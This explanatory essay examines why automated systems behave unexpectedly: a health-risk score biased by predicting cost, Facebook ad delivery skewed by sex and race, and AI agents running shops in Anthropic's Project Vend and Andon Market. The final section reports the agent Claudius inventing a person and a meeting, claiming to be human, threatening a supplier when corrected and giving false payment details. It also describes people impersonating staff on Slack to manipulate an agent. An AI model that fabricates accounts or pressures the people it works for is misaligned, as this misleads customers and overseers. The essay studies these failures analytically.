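Laboratory tests and other measurements showed the same pattern. At a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, which the researchers calculated would correspond to a 7.6% difference in death rates.

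Black patients were much sicker than White patients, with 1.90 chronic conditions on average against 1.20, so they should have been well over-represented above the automatic threshold. They made up 17.7% of the patients above it and 11.9% of the whole sample, and their average score was slightly higher than that of White patients. Someone who looked only at the scores and percentages, and not at how sick the patients were, might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

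To estimate how far the score fell short, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure shows the size of the gap, but a better score would not necessarily produce that share of Black patients. The simulation only replaced White patients with Black ones, so a very sick White patient below the threshold never gained a place. It also used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real score would have to predict. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, its highest-risk group was 26.7% Black.

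### An accurate forecast of the wrong quantity

Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. One lives near a good clinic and can take time off work for appointments, and her care costs $8,000 a year. The other has no car and can't take time off, so she misses appointments and her care costs $6,000. An algorithm forecasts both costs exactly. If a care programme takes everyone with a forecast of at least $7,000, the first patient gets a place and the second doesn't, and improving the algorithm's accuracy can't change that because both forecasts are already correct.

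The first patient's care costs $2,000 per condition and the second's $1,500. If other patients with good and poor access follow the same pattern, their scores work out like this:

| Forecast cost | Actual cost | Conditions with good access | Conditions with poor access |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $6,000 | 3 | 4 |
| $12,000 | $12,000 | 6 | 8 |

An auditor who compared forecast costs with actual costs would find no error in either group. Counting the conditions of patients with the same forecast would reveal that those with poor access to care had a third more conditions than the others.

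Both auditors are testing calibration, which means checking whether people with the same score turn out alike on average. For an outcome *Y* and a score *R*, the score is calibrated across the two groups if

average *Y* for Black patients with score *R* = average *Y* for White patients with score *R*

at every value of *R*. The answer depends on what *Y* is. With cost as *Y*, the real score nearly passed. At the median score, Black patients' care cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients' cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. With chronic conditions as *Y*, the score failed.

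The score could pass one test and fail the other because Black patients' care cost less at the same level of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, their care cost an average of $1,801 less a year, or $1,144 less when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

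*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) points out that people with similar needs but different access to care will probably have different past costs. Even insured patients may lack transport, time or childcare. How doctors treat patients and whether patients trust them can matter too. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care.

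Leaving race out of the inputs couldn't prevent the problem, because the bills already reflected unequal access to care. In the example, the program can correctly forecast from last year's low cost alone that the second patient's care will be cheap again. According to Healthcare Dive, Obermeyer told a Senate hearing that such software "predicted the cost accurately" but reinforced the inequality.

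### Changing only the target

If the choice of target caused the gap, changing only the target should change who gets the highest scores. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models the same way on two-thirds of their data, excluding race, and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

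The table shows what share of costs and conditions belonged to the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Model's target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

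The Black share nearly doubled from the first model to the third. Because the patients and the training method stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the choice of target was a cause. It is also the best candidate for the root cause. Unequal access to care came earlier, but a software company couldn't correct that, whereas it could have chosen a different target.

Predicting total cost was reasonable in some ways, since care management programmes exist partly to save money and other developers, including non-profit hospitals and government agencies, built similar scores. The program met its own objective. But care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A health system that cared only about its budget would therefore have had good reason to prefer the second model, which was the best at finding avoidable costs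 and also chose more Black patients.

### Did doctors correct the score?

The study didn't name the product, but a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database identified the developer as Optum. The company called the researchers' conclusion "misleading," saying that the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide selection and that the doctor's expertise was the most important.

The hospital's records show who joined the programme, which allows a partial check of this objection. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had kept the same enrolment rate in each percentile of the score but picked patients at random within it. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant in their test.

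Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile would have raised the Black share of those chosen to 26.9%. Doctors may have made some choices for good reasons that the data don't record, such as a patient's refusal to take part. Even so, their judgement did little to change the racial make-up the score had produced.

### A new target from the vendor

The researchers contacted the developer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients with commercial insurance, and found the same problem. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores.

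The researchers and the company then replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Because nothing else in the model changed, this was a second test of the cause, on a much larger group of patients.

The test slightly favors the new target. If the health part of the index relied on chronic conditions, the company was judging the new score partly by what it had trained the score to predict. Comparing blood pressure or kidney function at equal scores would have been a more independent check.

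The product's later history is also unclear. New York's financial and health regulators named it as Impact Pro in a letter of 25 October 2019 to UnitedHealth Group, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. They told the company to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. In February 2024, Obermeyer testified that he didn't know whether the algorithm was still on sale, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*.

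### How to repeat the check

The same method can be used on any score that decides who gets something:

1. Name the quantity that the decision should serve, before looking at what the model predicts.
2. Measure that quantity separately from the model's target.
3. Compare its average across groups of people with the same score.
4. If there is a gap, retrain the model on a different target, keep everything else fixed, and compare again.

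If the gap shrinks in the last step, the old target was at least part of the cause. Otherwise, the cause is more likely to be the inputs or errors in the new target.

A care management programme should arguably serve the patients who will benefit most, and they may not be the sickest. Someone with ten serious illnesses might gain less from an extra nurse than someone with three. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues worked within that assumption. Testing it would require offering places to some patients at random and comparing their outcomes with those of patients who got no offer.

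### A cost model without the gap

Another vendor, the consulting firm Milliman, ran the equal-score comparison on two of its own models and found no gap. *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (Rode and Leida, 2020) compared 135,247 Black people in Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans, with the same number of White people of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from one model, Black people had 21.5 chronic conditions on average and White people 21.7. In 10,000 random resamples of the data, the difference never exceeded 5%.

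Both models predict cost, so a cost target evidently doesn't always produce a gap. Rode and Leida suggest that their models avoided one because the models don't use past costs and make little use of procedure codes. This is plausible, because *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) revisits the care management case and finds that, when a developer has only a proxy to train on, leaving out some inputs can make a score both more accurate and more equitable. An input that helps to predict spending but adds nothing about illness can only make the score a worse measure of need.

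But Milliman's data, rather than the design of its models, may explain the result. In the age-matched sample, Black people had almost the same number of recorded conditions as White people (9.4 against 9.3), and their care cost about 7% more in the year being predicted. The original problem arose because Black patients' care cost less at the same level of illness, a gap that does not appear in these averages. A different model might therefore also have passed on the same data. Adding past costs to Milliman's models and repeating the comparison would show whether the design made the difference. Milliman sells the models it tested, so an independent repetition would also be useful.

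### Illness records depend on access too

A diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, so counting diagnoses can repeat the error of counting costs. Rode and Leida acknowledge that their comparison misses unrecorded conditions. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. Compared with a measure that also included blood tests, the model underestimated risk for every racial group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race as an input did not correct for the faulty target.

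This objection doesn't weaken the main finding of the 2019 study. If Black patients' illnesses were more likely to go undiagnosed, the true gap was larger than the reported one, which was 4.8 conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients. The objection is more serious for the remedy, because a score trained on recorded conditions would still understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

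Laboratory results exist only for people who had the test, so they are only a partial solution. If doctors tested Black patients only when they were already very ill, the results would exaggerate the gap. Surveys can help because they also reach people who haven't seen a doctor. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) used a national survey that asked people to rate their own health. In the group with the highest spending, care for Black people cost slightly more than care for White people, but Black people were considerably sicker, judging by their own health ratings, medical conditions, emergency visits and nights in hospital.

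### Audits since 2025

Recent research has done more to improve methods for finding such gaps than to show how today's care management scores perform. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) argue for addressing bias in the data itself and propose a measure based on how a model learns as it receives more data.

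In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2019 case using 48,784 patient-years (one patient followed for one year) of synthetic data. The original researchers had generated this data from the real records and released it in their place to protect patients' privacy. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues converted the commercial score into a prediction of chronic conditions and grouped patients who were similar in the features that predict illness.

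The converted score was accurate on average, predicting 1.35 conditions per patient against 1.36 observed. But it predicted 0.78 too few for the sickest third, mostly people with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too many for everyone else. It understated Black patients' needs more than White patients' for two reasons. About 49% of Black patient-years were in the sickest third, compared with 33% of White ones, and even within that third, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

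Modenesi and colleagues also trained one model on cost and another on chronic conditions. The racial gap was much smaller in the second, at 0.13 conditions overall, which is further evidence that the choice of target caused the gap. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a check by race alone would have missed. These results come from synthetic data, and the researchers warn that no audit of this kind can detect bias in the recorded outcome itself.

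Studies of other health models give mixed results. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, describes asthma models that made more errors for the poorest quarter of children, partly because 41% of those children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of better-off children. It also describes a social-risk model that performed about equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

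Modenesi and colleagues examined APACHE IVa, a score that hospitals use to predict deaths in intensive care. Death is a much better target in one respect, because a hospital records it regardless of how much care the patient received before. The score predicted that 11.0% of patients would die, and 8.1% did, but the researchers detected no gap between Black and White patients. Because few patients died and only a small share were Black, the researchers could make that comparison in only two broad groups, so they could have missed smaller gaps.

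## A job advertisement shown to more men than women

Facebook showed an advertisement for careers in science and technology to more men than women, although the advertiser had asked it to reach both. This looked irrational because the program was meant to get clicks, and women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it. It could also do harm, because people who never hear about a career may never apply for jobs in it.

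Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran the ad for a small careers website in 191 countries. It offered "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and addressed all adults. The table adds up the impressions, the number of times Facebook showed the ad:

| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Extra for men | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
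|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| All | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 28% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

Lambrecht and Tucker describe the gap as over 20%, and by these totals it is 28%. The gap in people reached is probably larger than the gap in impressions, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did. On average, the ad reached 228 fewer women than men in each country and age group, a large difference given that the average group had only 616 people.

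### Clicks, time online and women's position

Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it in every age group, so maximising clicks would not explain why more men were shown it. Facebook might instead have been trying to collect equal numbers of clicks from different groups, which would mean showing the ad less often to groups that were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker rejected this explanation because the number of clicks varied widely between age groups. Their reasoning is less convincing for sex, since the totals for men (3,570) and women (3,507) were nearly equal. However, they knew of no evidence that Facebook had such a policy.

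Women made up 54% of Facebook's American users and liked and commented on more posts than men did, so they were not harder to find there either. Facebook's planning tool for advertisers listed 33 million American women interested in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men.

The program might also have learned from earlier campaigns that advertisers in some countries seldom aim job ads at women. If so, the gap should have been wider where women had fewer opportunities. Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries by women's share of the workforce, girls' schooling, national income and a World Bank index of equality between the sexes. None of these made a significant difference to the gap. The test was rough because the equality index covered only 42 countries, and the researchers grouped countries without data with the low scorers.

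### Buying the cheaper audience

Lambrecht and Tucker favour an explanation based on price. Each time a user opens a page, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Advertisers of clothes, furniture and other goods compete in the same auctions as employers. If those advertisers bid more for women, an employer who bids the same amount for everyone will lose more auctions for women than for men.

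A fixed budget has a similar effect. Suppose an audience contains 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and it costs 1 cent to show an ad to a man and 1.5 cents to show it to a woman. A program that tries to reach as many people as possible will buy all the men first:

| Budget | Men reached | Women reached | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 5,000 | 0 | 100% |
| $80 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 71% |
| $125 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

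With $80, the advertiser could instead reach 3,200 men and 3,200 women, but that is 600 fewer people in total. The program chooses whom to reach by price, so if the two prices were swapped, it would show the ad to women first. Real prices vary from person to person, so the mix of men and women would change more gradually as the budget changed.

The careers website had set the same maximum bid for everyone, usually 20 cents a click, so it lost the auction when a woman's attention cost more than that. Lost auctions don't appear in the average price paid, so this explanation can still hold even though a click cost 12.1 cents on average from either sex.

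Lambrecht and Tucker therefore collected the bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers who wanted a good chance of winning. The suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. The difference was roughly 10 to 13 cents at ages 25 to 44, where the gap in impressions was also wide. But the two gaps match only loosely, since at ages 45 to 54 the suggested bids differed by only about 3 cents and men still received 37% more impressions. The estimates for individual age groups are imprecise.

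Advertisers might bid more for women because women's clicks can be worth more to them. In one online retailer's records, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men who clicked to put something in their shopping basket.

The researchers repeated the campaign in the United States on three other platforms, and men received more impressions on all of them. On Google's display network, men received 38,000 impressions and women 26,817, although women again clicked more. On Instagram, men received 9,595 impressions and women 1,560, but the men clicked about twice as often. The Instagram result is equally consistent with a program that follows clicks and one that follows prices. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence for the price explanation "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they never saw other advertisers' bids or the program itself.

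### Changing one thing at a time

An advertiser can test the price explanation by raising an ad's budget, which should increase the proportion of women among the people reached. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran identical Facebook ads to the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached with the lowest budgets and less than 45% with the highest.

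The researchers then fixed the budget and the target audience, ran their ads at the same time, and varied only the content. More than 75% of the people who saw a bodybuilding ad were men, and more than 90% of those who saw a cosmetics ad were women. Competition from other advertisers can't explain this difference, because both ads faced the same competitors for the same people.

To find out which part of an ad affected who saw it, the researchers removed the text, headline and picture, then put them back in stages. With only the web link left, men made up 48% of the bodybuilding ad's audience and 40% of the cosmetics ad's. Adding text and headlines made little difference, but adding the pictures restored most of the gap between the audiences. When the researchers swapped the pictures of two ads that had been running for six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within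 an hour. Click rates hadn't changed significantly, so users' responses were unlikely to have caused the reversal.

In the most revealing experiment, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures about 98% transparent, so that people saw blank white squares but the files still contained the image data. When the ads could go to any American adult, the audience was 58% men for ads with hidden masculine pictures and 44% men for ads with hidden feminine ones. Visible pictures produced about the same split. Users couldn't have been responding to the hidden pictures, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the images and using the result to choose the audience.

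Ali and colleagues ran ads for 11 kinds of job, with five different pictures for each, and targeted them all at the same audience. The people who saw the ads for timber work were more than 90% men, while those who saw the ads for supermarket cashiers were 85% women.

Facebook doesn't report the race of the people an ad reaches, so the researchers used voter records from North Carolina, which include race. They uploaded lists with White voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, then worked out each ad's racial split from where Facebook delivered it. They also repeated the housing ads with the areas reversed, in case people in one area preferred a certain kind of house. Ads for taxi drivers reached an audience that was about 75% Black, while ads for timber work reached one that was more than 70% White. The audience for some housing ads was over 72% Black, and for others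 as little as 51%.

These results show that Facebook's forecast of who would be interested could skew delivery even when the ads had the same budget and audience. They come from the researchers' own ads, so they can't show how job or housing ads perform in general.

They also weaken one step in Lambrecht and Tucker's argument. The click rates show how often women clicked the careers ad, but the auction depends on how often the platform expects them to click. Facebook might have classified the science picture as masculine and expected few women to respond. The ad drew only about three clicks per country from each age group of each sex, which gave the platform little evidence for correcting a wrong forecast.

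### How price and prediction combine

Both mechanisms can operate at once because a single formula contains them. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the version used by Meta, Facebook's parent company:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. The ad with the highest total value wins.

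Suppose three advertisers each bid 50 cents a click, and the quality score plays no part. Showing the best rival ad is worth 0.9 cents if the user is a man and 1.2 cents if the user is a woman, because other advertisers bid more to reach women.

| Advertisement | Forecast click rate (men, women) | Total value (men, women) | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science careers | 2%, 2% | 1.0 cents, 1.0 cents | Men only |
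| Timber work | 3%, 1% | 1.5 cents, 0.5 cents | Men only |
| Cosmetics | 1%, 3% | 0.5 cents, 1.5 cents | Women only |

The science ad misses women only because they cost more to reach than men, while the timber ad would miss them even if the cost were the same. An advertiser who saw only the results could not tell the two cases apart, but could do so by raising the bid to 65 cents. The science ad would then be worth 1.3 cents for either sex and would start to reach women. The timber ad would be worth only 0.65 cents for a woman and would still not reach them.

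Comparing different ads also helps to find the cause. Ali and colleagues found that, with the same budget and audience, some ads were shown mostly to men and others mostly to women. If price were the only cause, all of these ads should have been shown more to the same sex.

### Why advertisers' own tests mislead

Advertisers often run two versions of an ad to see which gets more clicks. Skewed delivery can bias the comparison, because the two versions may reach different groups of people.

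Suppose women click on a shop's ads 3% of the time and men 1%, whichever version they see. The platform shows version A to an audience that is 80% men and version B to one that is 80% women. Version A gets a click rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%, and version B gets 2.6%. The shop would conclude that B is almost twice as good, although neither men nor women are more likely to click on it.

Dividing the audience at random beforehand doesn't solve the problem. Ali and colleagues often gave their ads separate, randomly chosen audiences, and the platform still picked different sorts of people from each. The shop could compare women with women and men with men, since Facebook reports results by sex. That would remove the error in this example, but the platform might still be choosing women of different ages or interests for each version. For a fair test, the platform needs to choose at random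 who sees each version, as Instacart said it did with its prices, and switch off its forecasts while the test runs.

### What each remedy assumes

Facebook made its first major change in 2019. To settle several lawsuits, it stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. This change addresses unequal results caused by advertisers excluding people, but it can't correct those caused by price differences or the platform's forecasts. Ali and colleagues point out that a broader audience also gives the delivery program more people to choose from.

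Rules against targeting can even prevent a fix. If price is the cause, an advertiser could run separate campaigns for men and women and spend enough on each to reach equal numbers. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, but Facebook rejected the ads because job advertisers weren't allowed to exclude either sex. Lambrecht and Tucker also doubt that publishing the program's code would help. If they are right about prices, a reader wouldn't see the bias in the code, only an instruction to keep advertisers' costs down.

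In June 2022, the American government alleged that Meta's own delivery of housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, partly because its algorithms used those characteristics to predict which ads were relevant to whom. Meta settled within days. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the housing law, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. It also dropped a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's chosen audience, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

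While a housing ad runs, this system compares the people who have seen it with the people who could have. If men account for half of the eligible impressions but only 40% of the ad's actual impressions, the variance is 10%, because that share of impressions would have to move to restore the balance. The system then raises or lowers the bids Meta places on the advertiser's behalf. This remedy doesn't depend on the lawsuit's claim that prediction was to blame, because it measures who saw the ad and can offset a high price as well as a low prediction.

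In January 2023, the Justice Department announced targets that required variance of 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running pairs of identical ads, one with it and one without. The system reduced variance, but advertisers reached fewer people for the same money. If women cost more to reach, some of this loss is unavoidable, as the $80 example shows. But when the researchers split an ad's budget instead, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost to advertisers. At least part of the extra cost therefore came from Meta's design.

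They also found gaps in the settlement's terms. The targets count impressions instead of people, so showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women would improve the figures. The targets also give a small ad the same weight as a huge one, so Meta could meet them by adjusting mainly small advertisers' campaigns. The researchers show that the terms permit this, not that Meta did it. The outside reviewer would have trouble finding out whether it did, because the reviewer works from totals that Meta supplies and runs no test ads.

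In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to run real job listings with neutral pictures and wording, according to a lawyer quoted in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). Its complaints led to two findings of indirect discrimination, in which a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook showed ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women. It said Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

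France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Kumararajah writes in *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* that ads for mechanics went almost entirely to men and those for preschool teachers mainly to women, and that Meta had three months to outline its corrections. Reuters reported that Meta rejected the ruling (*Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

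Both bodies' findings fit the prediction explanation better than the price explanation, because ads for some jobs were shown mainly to men and ads for others mainly to women. *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* reports that Meta had earlier told Global Witness it didn't allow advertisers to target job ads by gender. That addresses only the complaint that advertisers were excluding people.

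Researchers have since moved from test ads to a live campaign. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examines ads that promote resources for small business owners and designs a way to reduce the skew in their delivery. It also notes that if one group does respond to an ad more often, even perfect forecasts will skew delivery, and requiring equal shares will lose the advertiser some responses. For a job ad, though, a click is only a proxy, as medical spending was in the health-risk score. The employer wants suitable applicants, and the group that clicks less often may contain just as many of them.

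## Shops run by AI agents

In spring 2025, an AI agent running a small office shop passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It also sold metal cubes at a loss. These decisions looked irrational because the agent's instructions were to make a profit. At one point it also claimed to be a person.

An investigator can ask an agent built on a large language model why it did something, which is impossible with a repricing program or an order router. But the answer is only more text from the same model, and it can be false.

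Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the trial, which Anthropic ran for about a month with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model. Under its instructions, it was to generate profits by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. Claudius could search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and secretly acted as the wholesaler. Claudius could save notes and read them later, because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can process at once.

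### How the shop lost money

An employee jokingly asked Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes and sold them at a loss. Claudius also received a $100 offer for Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which would have earned about $85, but replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

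For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

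### Four explanations

AI companies train models to be helpful assistants, and Anthropic speculates that this made Claudius too willing to grant requests. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines and six language models, and describes all the agents as far too eager to please. One agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 during a happy hour. Reminding an agent of its profit goal helped, as would be expected if the urge to please was competing with that goal. But this doesn't explain Claudius's failure to buy the Irn-Bru, because buying the drinks would have pleased the customer and made money.

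Missing cost information explains the price of the cubes better than the price of the Coke Zero. Claudius could have researched what the cubes cost, but nothing required it to do so before quoting a price, and its inventory system didn't always show what it had paid. With the Coke Zero, a customer told Claudius the fact it was missing, and Claudius kept the price the same.

Lost memory could explain the return of the discounts. If the decision to abolish them had dropped out of the context window and Claudius hadn't reread its notes, it would have handled the next request as if it had never made the decision. But Claudius may also have remembered the decision and given in to customers anyway. To tell the two apart, an investigator could check whether the decision was in the text the model received just before it issued the first new discount code. Anthropic's report doesn't include that text,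 though it calls memory a substantial problem.

The customers contributed too. Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave, so it faced more pressure than most shopkeepers do. It refused requests for harmful substances but agreed to lower prices. At one of Andon Labs' other machines, people copied an Andon employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to offer MacBooks for $5 each. This worked because the scaffolding (everything built around the model to make it an agent) showed only users' names, so the agent couldn't tell two people with the same name apart. A human had to approve purchases, so no order went through.

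### The agent that claimed to be a person

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons, to sign a contract. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

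Claudius then wrote in its notes that it had met with security staff, who told it that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke to believe it was a person. No such meeting took place. After giving employees this explanation, Claudius returned to normal.

Anthropic says it doesn't know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. The episode began the day before April Fool's Day, so the date is unlikely to have caused it, though it may have helped to end it. Anthropic notes that the setup was partly deceptive, because Claudius's instructions said it was using email when it was using Slack. It adds that models can be unpredictable when they work through long histories. The Decoder reports that agents in an early simulation by Andon Labs sometimes spiralled into conspiracy theories, which makes the long history a plausible factor.

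One episode isn't enough to test either idea. An investigator with a copy of Claudius's notes and messages from just before it mentioned Sarah could restart the agent from that point many times, with and without the false information about email. If the confusion returned much more often with the false information, the deception was probably part of the cause.

### Changing many things at once

Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed the shop. In December, Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) described the results:

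| Change | Fault it addressed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 | Poor judgement in general | No separate result |
| Purchase costs always visible | Selling below cost | Fewer weeks with a loss, after all the changes |
| Customer records and reminders | Forgotten orders and promises | No separate result |
| Required checks of cost and delivery time before a quote | Hasty, low quotes | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waiting times |
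| A second agent as manager | Discounts and free items | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times the refunds and twice the store credits |
| A third agent for custom goods | One agent doing too many jobs | A profit on many of the custom goods |

The shop began to make money, but nobody can say how much each change contributed. Anthropic adjusted the system throughout, with no clear boundary between the two phases. It also improved the instructions. Meanwhile, employees were growing tired of asking for discounts, which would have reduced the number of discounts even if the agent had stayed the same.

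Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. It doubts the value of the manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Cash refused over 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Both used the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared the same blind spots.

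The fall in discounts is a poor measure of success because a refund usually costs more than a discount. For example, 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 cost a shop $300. If the shop cuts discounts by 80% and triples refunds, the total rises to $340. Anthropic doesn't report the amounts, so the real total could have risen or fallen.

A fairer test would have changed one thing at a time or compared shops with and without the manager. By the end of the second phase, Claudius was running shops in San Francisco, New York and London, so Anthropic could have given the manager to some of them for a month and then to the others.

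Claudius still made mistakes when its customers wanted it to. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. When someone reported thefts, Claudius offered them a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try the setups from both phases. According to Futurism, the AI there bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. The shop's profits at Anthropic therefore probably depended partly on who its customers were.

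### A shop in San Francisco

On 10 April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than any in Project Vend. The agent chose the goods and hired people to sell them.

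Luna, the AI agent running the shop, ordered too many candles (Bloomberg Law, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish report relaying the New York Times, says Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and put them on sale in the shop. Scheduling errors closed the shop for several days.

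Luna had $60,000 of its $100,000 budget left by September, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). SFGate's reporter wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Five months' rent, $37,500, would account for nearly all of the $40,000 drop, but the published figures don't show whether the budget covers rent. They are therefore weak evidence of how well Luna chose its stock. A better measure would be its profit on each item sold, compared with that of a similar shop under a human manager.

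In August, Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave the employee warnings and arranged training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out.

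This is better evidence of a memory problem than the discounts that kept returning at Claudius's shop, because the policy was still in storage and Luna had failed to look it up. But Andon Labs asked a leading question, and an agent eager to please might have taken it as a hint. To find out how much the hint mattered, Andon Labs could repeat the exchange from the same records, supplying the policy and leaving out the question about the employee.

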